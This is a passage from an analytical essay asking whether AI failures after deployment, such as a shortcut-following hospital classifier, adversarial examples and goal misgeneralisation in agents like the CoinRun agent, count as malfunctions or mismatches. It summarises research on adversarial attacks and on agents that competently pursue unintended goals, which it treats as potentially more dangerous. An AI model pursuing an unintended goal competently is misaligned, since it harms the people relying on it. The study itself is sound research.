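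A change of hospital is a harder case, because the marker detector no longer contributes to diagnosis in the new hospital. If a component has a function only where it contributes, the detector has no function there and so cannot be failing at it. Cummins's account had the same problem with a heart that has stopped. Williams avoids this problem by referring to a component's "characteristic contribution", but we then have to specify the setting in which the contribution is characteristic. If that setting is the training hospital, the detector still responds to the marker, as it characteristically does, but responding no longer helps with diagnosis.

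The definition for whole systems is also broad. If a doctor used the classifier to look for broken ribs, finding them would become its deployment function. The classifier would regularly fail at this, but few people would say that anything was wrong with it. Houkes and Vermaas could call this improper use, since it departs from the designers' plan. Williams's definition makes no such exception, so failing to perform a deployment function can't be enough for a malfunction.

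Williams is right that people who study models mostly care about current uses, but they also want to predict failures, and training history is very useful for that. Someone who knows that the training hospital sent its sickest patients to one scanner has good reason to expect trouble elsewhere. Knowing only that people use the model for diagnosis gives no such reason. The model follows the marker because of how it was trained, and this is bad because of what people want the model to do. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, treats the relation between training objectives, a system's tasks and people's intentions as an open question.

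### Verdicts on the hospital classifier

Causal-role accounts offer another candidate for a model's function, which is its contribution to a larger system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter, whose function is the part it plays in managing email. The classifier's function would be its contribution to, for example, the hospital's procedure for deciding whom to treat first.

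The table applies each account to the classifier that follows the marker.

| Account | Function assigned | Verdict in the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training as selection, by what triggers the response | To respond to the marker | It performs its function, but doing so no longer helps. This is a mismatch. |
| Training as selection, by what earned the reward | To indicate the disease | It fails because the marker no longer goes with the disease. This is also a mismatch. |
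| Training as selection, with a strict population requirement | None, unless engineers chose it over rival models | Without a selected function, it cannot malfunction. |
| Designers' intentions, for hospitals in general | To diagnose patients in any hospital | It malfunctions, on Baker's definition. |
| Designers' intentions, for the training hospital only | To diagnose patients there | It does not malfunction, because the new hospital is outside its intended conditions. |
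| Deployment function | To diagnose the new hospital's patients | It fails at its function. Whether it malfunctions depends on a further rule about proper use. |
| Causal role | To help the hospital decide whom to treat first | It contributes nothing useful, so it has no such function there. |

Both mismatch verdicts rely on Millikan's Normal conditions. The link between marker and disease is one of these conditions because it helps explain how the classifier came to be rewarded, and the new hospital lacks that link. Changing the description of the classifier's function from "respond to the marker" to "indicate the disease" therefore changes whether it is failing at its function, but not whether it is malfunctioning.

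How the detector's function is described does affect which kind of mismatch this is. If its proximal function is to respond to the marker, this is a signal failure, because the detector responds as it should to a marker that no longer indicates the disease. If its proximal function is to indicate the disease, the case looks more like a fuel failure, because the detector needs a link between marker and disease that is missing at the new hospital. Fagerberg devised these categories for organisms, so applying them to trained models relies on an analogy. The analogy works only if a network's parts have proximal functions, which the population objection puts in some doubt.

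If the designers' intentions determine the classifier's function, whether its failure at a new hospital is a malfunction or a mismatch depends on which hospitals they had in mind. If they never considered the question, their intentions support neither verdict. A deployment function, which comes from how people use the classifier, fills this gap because the new hospital's staff use it to diagnose their patients. But defining function this way also lets any customer extend the classifier's function by using it somewhere else.

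The range the classifier's makers intended and the use its customers make of it are better guides to whether to trust it than what training rewarded. A doctor in the new hospital needs correct diagnoses, and the classifier doesn't provide them by following the marker as closely as before. The new hospital also differs from an airless room because its images still show the genuine sign, which a better classifier could follow. If the classifier's function is to diagnose patients there, the weight of 2.94 it gives to the marker is something in the classifier itself that prevents it from doing better.

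## Are adversarial examples and wrongly learned goals defects or products of training?

The hospital classifier's failures are systematic, since anyone who knows about the scanner's marker can predict which patients it will misdiagnose. Two other well-known kinds of failure are also systematic. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. In both cases, the failure may come from something that worked well in training.

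### Misleading pictures

A network that correctly labels a picture of a panda may label it a gibbon after researchers change the picture in a way people cannot see. Stickers on a stop sign can make a recognition system classify it as a yield sign (both examples are from Buckner, 2020, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*). Such attacks are a kind of distribution shift, because the attacker picks inputs that would rarely appear among ordinary photographs.

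*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously regarded these examples as bugs that a better model would not have, caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data.

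Their argument depends on distinguishing robust features from non-robust ones. Suppose a model has to tell dogs (Y = +1) from cats (Y = −1). A feature f is any number computed from the picture X, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if E[Y · f(X)] is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the correct animal.
- It is robustly useful if E[min Y · f(X + δ)] is also above zero, where the minimum is over all the small changes δ that an attacker may make.

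A non-robust feature helps classify unaltered pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the correct label. Suppose an attacker can shift any feature's value by up to 0.5. A feature whose average agreement with the label, E[Y · f(X)], is 1 still averages 0.5 after the attack. A weaker feature that starts at 0.3 falls to −0.2, so it now tends to indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training only lowers the error on unaltered pictures, and both features help with that.

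### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To find out whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost nothing else could help. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a reduced version of ImageNet. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a model on the original photographs in the ordinary way.
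2. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the model classifies it as a cat.
4. Put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat".
5. Train a new model on the new set, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. In one version, the researchers chose each target label at random. In another, they chose it based on the original class, so that all dogs might be labeled "cat" and all cats "ship".

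| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary reduced-ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is stronger evidence despite its lower accuracy, because that training set always pairs the visible shape of a dog with the label "cat". A model that learned from visible shapes would therefore call real dogs cats and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come from patterns that people do not see.

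In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a model trained to resist attacks. New models trained on it in the ordinary way were accurate on normal photographs and fairly resistant to attack, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method.

Their account also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If the useful but fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed targets. Attacks made for the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

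### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments, along with a reply by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed examples that did not fool other networks and from which new models could not learn anything useful. He also made an artificial dataset on which networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the networks overfitted, learning accidental details of their training examples. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They had meant only that fixing such bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, which is a weaker claim than the title of the original paper.

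Gabriel Goh pointed out that altering a photograph towards a random target might shift its visible features slightly in that direction. A new model could then learn a little from those features, and Goh found a small effect of this kind. It cannot explain the result for fixed targets, where visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new model was merely learning from the old one, a process called distillation, because the old model had determined how to alter each picture. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but argued that the alterations must have contained some patterns that are useful on ordinary photographs, because otherwise the new model would have done badly on them.

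Whether the experiments point to a malfunction depends on which kind of pattern causes the error. If the altered panda picture contains a useful pattern that normally goes with gibbons, the error looks like a signal failure. The part of the network that detects the pattern responds as it did in training, but an attacker has added it to a picture of the wrong animal, much as an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past a frog. If the error comes from overfitting, the case for calling the model defective is stronger, because the pattern did not help classify new pictures even within the training distribution.

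Unlike the hospital marker, which stops working at the next hospital, a non-robust feature such as a faint pattern in photographs of gibbons might work wherever nobody tampers with the photographs. On Baker's definition, a sign reader that stickers can fool is malfunctioning if its makers designed it for streets where people put stickers on signs.

### Lens flare and other artefacts

Buckner thinks some non-robust features may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts in this sense are systematic by-products of an instrument's interaction with the world. Lens flare, for example, appears in a photograph because of how light passes through the camera, and no object in the scene corresponds to it. But it isn't random, and someone who understands it could use it to work out where the light came from.

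Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. Because the overshoot marks where the jump is, it might help someone time heartbeats from an electrical recording. But it also distorts the signal's value there, which could cause serious mistakes for someone using the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

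Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these artefacts to one processing step and reduced them by replacing that step. If some non-robust features have a similar origin, engineers might be able to remove them without changing the training data.

The features that adversarial examples exploit might also be real patterns that people cannot perceive. Buckner compares them to the colours that some birds see in each other's feathers, which are invisible to most humans. Analysing the same data with many different methods could help settle the question, since a pattern that keeps appearing is less likely to be a by-product of any one method. Adversarial examples fool networks of different designs, which is some evidence that the patterns are real. This evidence is not conclusive, because those designs may share the processing step that produces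 the patterns.

Goh described a kind of feature that mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner thinks we may regard this kind as an unwanted artefact. An attacker can reverse the mixture by changing the useless part. However, Engstrom and colleagues point out that such mixtures cannot explain their result for fixed targets, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new model would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

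*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. If this is right, some adversarial examples exploit the way the network stores information, which would make them more like artefacts than patterns in the data.

We can call a pattern an artefact without knowing whether the model is malfunctioning. A camera that produces lens flare in bright sun is usually working properly. As the heartbeat example shows, the same by-product can help with one task and interfere with another, so we have to know what the model is for to judge whether it is malfunctioning.

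### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

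The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes collected the coin by bumping into it on the way.

Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a failure of capability, the agent no longer does anything useful. In CoinRun, for example, it might die or get stuck. In a failure of objective, it acts competently but seems to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They define an agent's objective as a goal that helps an observer predict its behaviour. "Get to the end of the level" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "get the coin", whether or not anything inside the agent represents that goal.

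They consider failures of objective potentially more dangerous than failures of competence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent with the wrong objective can do more harm the more capable it is. A mismatch is therefore not necessarily milder than a malfunction.

*Goal Misgeneralization*, the 2022 paper that helped to give the phenomenon its name, adds a further condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* applies the term only when three things are true in the new environment:

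- the model is capable of the intended task;
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal;
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A model counts as capable of a task if it would do the task well given a suitable prompt, or given far less training than learning it from scratch would take. The definition excludes models that break or act at random.

One agent in the paper shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included the penalties.

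A model can also learn the wrong goal without any reward. In one experiment, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was shown ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When then asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

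The CoinRun agent less clearly meets the condition about capability. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved their performance, but methods that relied on an agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent had the skills to reach a coin but could not recognise one. In that case, saying that the agent "ignored" the coin would be misleading, even if a little training might teach it to recognise coins.

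### How many moved coins are enough?

An agent that has only seen coins at the end of a level has no evidence about whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level. Koch and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents pursued the wrong goal less often as the percentage rose. The results are plotted without exact rates, but placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels appears to have cut these failures to about a third. A companion page to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes another agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level. It learned to collect the coin wherever it was.

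Later work shows a few such levels are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three simple maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner in new levels unless the cheese had been elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. A game with keys and chests needed a similar percentage, while 1% was enough in the third.

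Rare exceptions may have little effect on training. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average, and a mouse that always finds the cheese earns 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

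They also tested a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the cheese is somewhere else the mouse can reach. A second program finds levels with high regret and gives the agent more practice on them. In theory, an agent that makes its worst regret small enough cannot have this problem. In the tests, the regret-based methods all succeeded in the corner game when the cheese was elsewhere in just 1% of the original levels. But in the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible reward badly. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, so someone must already have decided what the agent should do there.

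These experiments help separate products of training from defects in it. When the coin never moves, an agent that runs to the end of the level can earn every available reward, so it has learned its training data as well as the hospital classifier did. When the cheese is outside the corner in 5% of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner misses up to 5% of the reward in training, so training has fallen slightly short of its objective. The two agents may behave similarly in a new level, but the case for calling the mouse defective is stronger.

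### Can a broken system fail intelligently?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an argument in 2018 that seems to favour mismatch. He distinguished benign failures, in which a model becomes incompetent in a new situation, from malign ones, in which it competently does something harmful. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, a question on an online forum, quotes the central passage. The argument runs as follows:

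1. Gradient descent can make part of a model intelligent only by adjusting what that part does on the training distribution.
2. A part that never or hardly ever does anything there cannot be intelligent.
3. A malign failure requires intelligent behaviour.
4. So a malign failure must use parts that were active in training, "just under different conditions that cause it to behave badly".

The person asking the question concluded, more optimistically, that a model too far from its training distribution to pursue the right goal will not act intelligently either. CoinRun is a counterexample to that conclusion but not to Christiano's argument. The agent practised running and jumping in every training level, and it later used the same skills to go past the coin. According to one forum reply, machinery that worked in training may keep working without aiming at the same goal. According to another,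 the patterns a model's skills depend on may hold for longer than those its good behaviour depends on.

If Christiano is right, an intelligent failure shows that much of the model is still working. The CoinRun agent jumped as effectively in the new levels as it had in training, but reaching the end of a level no longer went with a reward. Koch and colleagues compare such agents to humans, whose taste for high-calorie food was useful to their ancestors but now often leads to obesity. Biologists describe this sort of case as a mismatch.

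But Christiano's argument concerns where a model's skills come from, and a fault could misdirect intact skills. Suppose an agent has learned to find coins anywhere, and then a memory error makes its coin detector respond to walls instead. The agent might run and jump as well as ever while heading for the wrong thing. It would be malfunctioning, even though all of Christiano's argument would still hold. Incompetence doesn't establish malfunction either, since the agent with the upside-down view got stuck although nothing inside it had changed.

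| | A fault has changed the agent | Only the environment has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent loses its skills** | Damaged parameters make it run into obstacles | It gets stuck when its view is upside down |
| **The agent skilfully does the wrong thing** | A memory error makes its coin detector respond to walls | It runs past a coin that is no longer at the end of the level |

The right-hand column contains mismatches if we compare each agent only with its state at the end of training. But if the makers of the CoinRun agent wanted it to collect coins wherever they were, then by Baker's definition it malfunctions when it runs past one. The coin is still there to be used, like the genuine sign in the new hospital's images, but the agent lacks a tendency to go towards coins, which it didn't need in its training levels.

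## How can an investigator tell which kind of failure has occurred?

An investigator often starts with a single fact, which is that a model makes more errors in use than it did in testing. A corrupted copy, a bug in the surrounding software and a change in the patients could all have the same effect on the error rate. Four checks help to tell them apart, and they work best in this order:

1. Rerun the original test set on the deployed copy.
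2. Check the input pipeline, the software that prepares each input for the model.
3. Compare the inputs the model now receives with its training inputs.
4. Split the rise in error according to what has changed.

If the deployed copy reproduces its original score when the original test is rerun, it is probably intact. The rerun should use the same software and hardware that serve users, because a laboratory copy may work properly when the deployed one does not. An image classifier should give almost exactly the same answers to the same images, so even a few changed answers are worth investigating. A chatbot's output is partly random, so its score varies between runs, which can make a small fault hard to detect.

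The pipeline may still be at fault even if the model scores well on the rerun, because engineers often store test images already prepared for the model. To check the pipeline, they can send one raw image through it at both sites and compare the numbers that reach the model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that one hospital's emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. If a difference like that is causing the errors, engineers can invert the images back without changing the model.

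An investigator can compare the inputs without knowing any correct answers, for example by training a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the training data or from the place of use. If it does no better than chance, the inputs are probably alike, and a change in P(Y given X) is the likely cause of the extra errors. If it predicts well, the inputs have shifted, but the shift may be harmless. For instance, a new border around every scan would be easy to detect but might not affect any diagnoses.

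The split comes last because it needs correct answers from the place of use, which can be expensive to collect, and because it can mislead anyone who skips the earlier checks. If a bug turns every image upside down, the images will differ from the training images, and the split will make a broken pipeline look like a distribution shift.

### Splitting the rise in error

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a way to do the split. The difficulty is that we can compare the right answers in two places only for inputs that occur in both. They therefore construct a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both places. If p(x) is the probability of an input x in training and q(x) is its probability in use, the shared distribution is

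s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means that we scale the results so that they add up to 1. The method then goes from the training distribution to the new one in three steps and records how much the error rises at each:

- **Harder familiar inputs.** Replace the training inputs with the shared ones, but keep the training relation between inputs and answers. The error rises if the new place has more of the cases that the model already found hard.
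- **Changed answers.** Keep the shared inputs, but switch to the new P(Y given X).
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** Keep the new P(Y given X), and replace the shared inputs with the ones the model actually meets in use. The error rises if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Each step starts where the last one ended, so the three rises add up to the whole.

The shared distribution is a construction, so nobody can collect cases from it. Cai and colleagues approximate it by reweighting real cases, using a classifier that estimates which place an input came from. If there are equal numbers of cases from both places, each case is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from the other place. Inputs that could easily have come from either place therefore get substantial weight in both samples.

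The hospital classifier shows how this works. It follows the scanner's marker, and its error rises from 5% in the training hospital to 50% in the new one. If we take the genuine sign and the marker as the inputs, all that matters is whether the two clues agree:

| | Clues agree | Clues disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, training hospital | 77% | 23% |
| Share of patients, new hospital | 50% | 50% |
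| Share of patients, shared distribution | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Error rate, training hospital | 1.3% | 17.4% |
| Error rate, new hospital | 20% | 80% |

The shared figures come from the formula. For agreement it gives 0.77 × 0.50 / 1.27 ≈ 0.303, and for disagreement 0.23 × 0.50 / 0.73 ≈ 0.158. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 65.8% and 34.2%. We can then work out the average error at each stage:

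| Inputs | Relation between inputs and answers | Error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | Training hospital | 5.0% | |
| Shared | Training hospital | 6.8% | 1.8 points |
| Shared | New hospital | 40.5% | 33.7 points |
| New hospital | New hospital | 50.0% | 9.5 points |

About three quarters of the 45-point rise therefore comes from changed answers. Each part of the rise suggests a different remedy. If most of it came from harder familiar inputs, engineers could try weighting the training cases that resemble the new patients more heavily. If most came from unfamiliar inputs, they would need new examples of the missing kind. When the answers have changed, reweighting the old data may not help, and engineers may need newly labelled cases or different inputs.

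Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had jobs, and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changed answers, 0.8 to harder familiar inputs and 1.4 to unfamiliar ones. A new model trained in West Virginia with education added to its inputs reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

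They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Nearly all of the 17-point drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, reweighting alone raised it from 69% to 80%.

### What the split leaves open

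The hospital figures look more precise than they are. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions would also work, such as one proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). With that choice, the 45 points split into 1.4, 32.5 and 11.1. They also warn against reading much into how the method divides the effect of changed inputs between harder inputs and unfamiliar ones. In the hospital example, every combination of clues occurred in training, so none is strictly unfamiliar, and disagreement among the clues has only become more common.

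The choice of inputs matters more. If we describe each image by its marker alone, the inputs are the same in both hospitals, because half of the patients in each have a marker that points to disease. All 45 points then come from changed answers. In the census example, the inputs were related to employment differently in each state because they left out education. The same shift can therefore count as a change in the inputs or in the answers, depending on what somebody chose to record.

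The three parts need not have three separate causes. In the hospital example, they all arise because the new hospital assigns patients to scanners differently. The split depends on the model as well as the hospitals. A model that follows the genuine sign has an error of 20% at both hospitals, so its error doesn't rise overall. Its split is still 9.1, −9.1 and 0 points, because the change in P(Y given X) lowers this model's error on the shared inputs.

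A model's internal representation can also affect the split. In an experiment with satellite images, Cai and colleagues applied the method to the features that each network had learned. For an ordinarily trained network, changed features accounted for the whole drop of about 7 points. A second network was trained to make its representations of old and new images indistinguishable. It did no better overall on the new images, because changed features accounted for only 1.7 points of its drop but a changed relation between features and answers accounted for another 5.3.

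The method fails if the two places have no inputs in common, which is a practical problem with X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from two hospital systems. Few of those images could be mistaken for ones from the other system, so an investigator would have to compare something coarser than the images, such as the patients' ages or a few findings. The method also needs an error measure that averages over individual cases, which excludes several common medical scores.

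Even a perfect split would not show whether the model malfunctioned. The two identical classifiers, one trained on purpose on a single hospital's images and the other trained that way because of a loading error, would give the same split. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the training records and a statement of what the makers intended.

### Faults in the software that runs a model

Some failures are plainly malfunctions. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one version of the model, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally made very unlikely words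 probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third involved a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular kind of chip, and sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration.

These failures could occur without any change in the users' questions. With the compiler bug, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers fixed the problems by correcting the routing and undoing the faulty changes, without retraining the model. Those fixes would not have resolved a mismatch between the model and the users' questions.

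Even so, the bugs were hard to find. Anthropic says its usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Random variation can also hide a small decline. Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of answering each of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its score will typically differ from 95% by about 0.7 points. A bug that spoils 0.8% of its answers lowers the expected score by about the same amount, so a single rerun could easily look normal. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run its tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

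An investigator has to specify which part of the system is in question. If a router mistakenly sends a short request to a server set up for long texts, the server may be working perfectly, but the routing is faulty and so is the service as a whole.

### Is the lower score a real loss?

Zech and colleagues built the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe, which had learned to recognise hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

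A model trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. This drop may not reflect a loss of ability, because the model scored even lower when researchers tested it on each of its home hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The combined score was high because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without considering the lungs, scored 0.861 on the combined set. In Indiana, recognising the hospital could not help to rank the patients, because they all came from the same network. The model ranked them about as well as it ranked patients within Mount Sinai. Its score was lower in Indiana than on the combined set mainly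 because it could no longer benefit from telling two hospitals apart, which would never have helped a doctor at either of them.

To test whether differences in prevalence encourage this shortcut, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The model trained on the set where pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. The model trained on the set where 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia scored 0.899 and 0.641. This second model seems to have been worse at detecting signs of pneumonia in the lungs as well as better at recognising hospitals, though this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

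This kind of experiment is stronger evidence about the cause than a split, because the researchers changed only one thing. A damaged copy is also an unlikely explanation, since the models with the largest differences in prevalence did very well on held-out images from their own hospitals. The shortcut came from the training data, as it did in the hospital example.

Differences in labelling complicate the comparison between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter criteria. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore come from differences in what counted as "pneumonia", so an investigator should compare the labelling methods as well as the images.

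### Is the model the part that failed?

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, made good diagnoses but had problems in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the system's requirements for image quality conflicted with what clinics with limited resources could provide.

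MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Google's engineers had designed the system to reject poor photographs to keep its diagnoses accurate. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images then had to visit a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload each image for analysis.

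The system worked as its designers intended when it rejected a dark photograph. It lacked the clear image it needed for a diagnosis, so this resembles a fuel failure. The slow connections were a fuel failure of the screening service, because the model could not analyse a picture that had not arrived.

The diagnoses themselves were accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. The system detected 91.4% of the cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists.

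An investigator who counted only wrong diagnoses could have missed the problem in the clinics, because a rejected image isn't a wrong diagnosis. Someone would have to decide how bad a rejection is compared with a missed case before splitting the rise in error. The researchers' remedy was also outside the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patients' records, where previously all of these patients had been referred automatically. But Beede also thinks AI systems need training to handle differences in lighting between clinics. If Google meant the system for ordinary clinics, the strict threshold was arguably a design flaw.

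It is also hard to say which part failed when Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that a power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed the cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing after the traffic lights went dark.

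Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to the cars' requests for confirmation, not to a failure to recognise traffic lights without power. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

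If this account is right, a single dark signal was a familiar input, but the number of them was new. A test of one car at one junction would probably have gone well. The method of Cai and colleagues would also have trouble here, because it averages over cases as if each had its own separate error, while a car's delay that Saturday depended on how many other cars were waiting. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of the taxis were blocking each other, and clearing them may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

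Each car lacked a prompt answer that it needed, so for the individual car this was a fuel failure. By Baker's definition, however, the service as a whole malfunctioned, because a power cut was among the conditions its makers had in mind. Waymo says it has always developed its technology for the world as it is, "including when infrastructure fails". The company's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

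More recent incidents are harder to diagnose. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after what the company called "construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Waymo also paused its San Francisco service when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Floods and roadworks may be unfamiliar inputs, but a car can block a street either because it cannot recognise deep water or because it recognises the water and stops as designed. An investigator would need the cars' records to tell which had happened.

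### When outsiders cannot rerun the test

A hospital that buys a model may not have access to the original test set, which it needs for the first check. Researchers studying Epic's sepsis model have had to rely on comparisons between hospitals instead. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that the model had an AUC of only 0.63. It identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed it. These results were worse than earlier reports suggested.

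*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version of the model used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. But its AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

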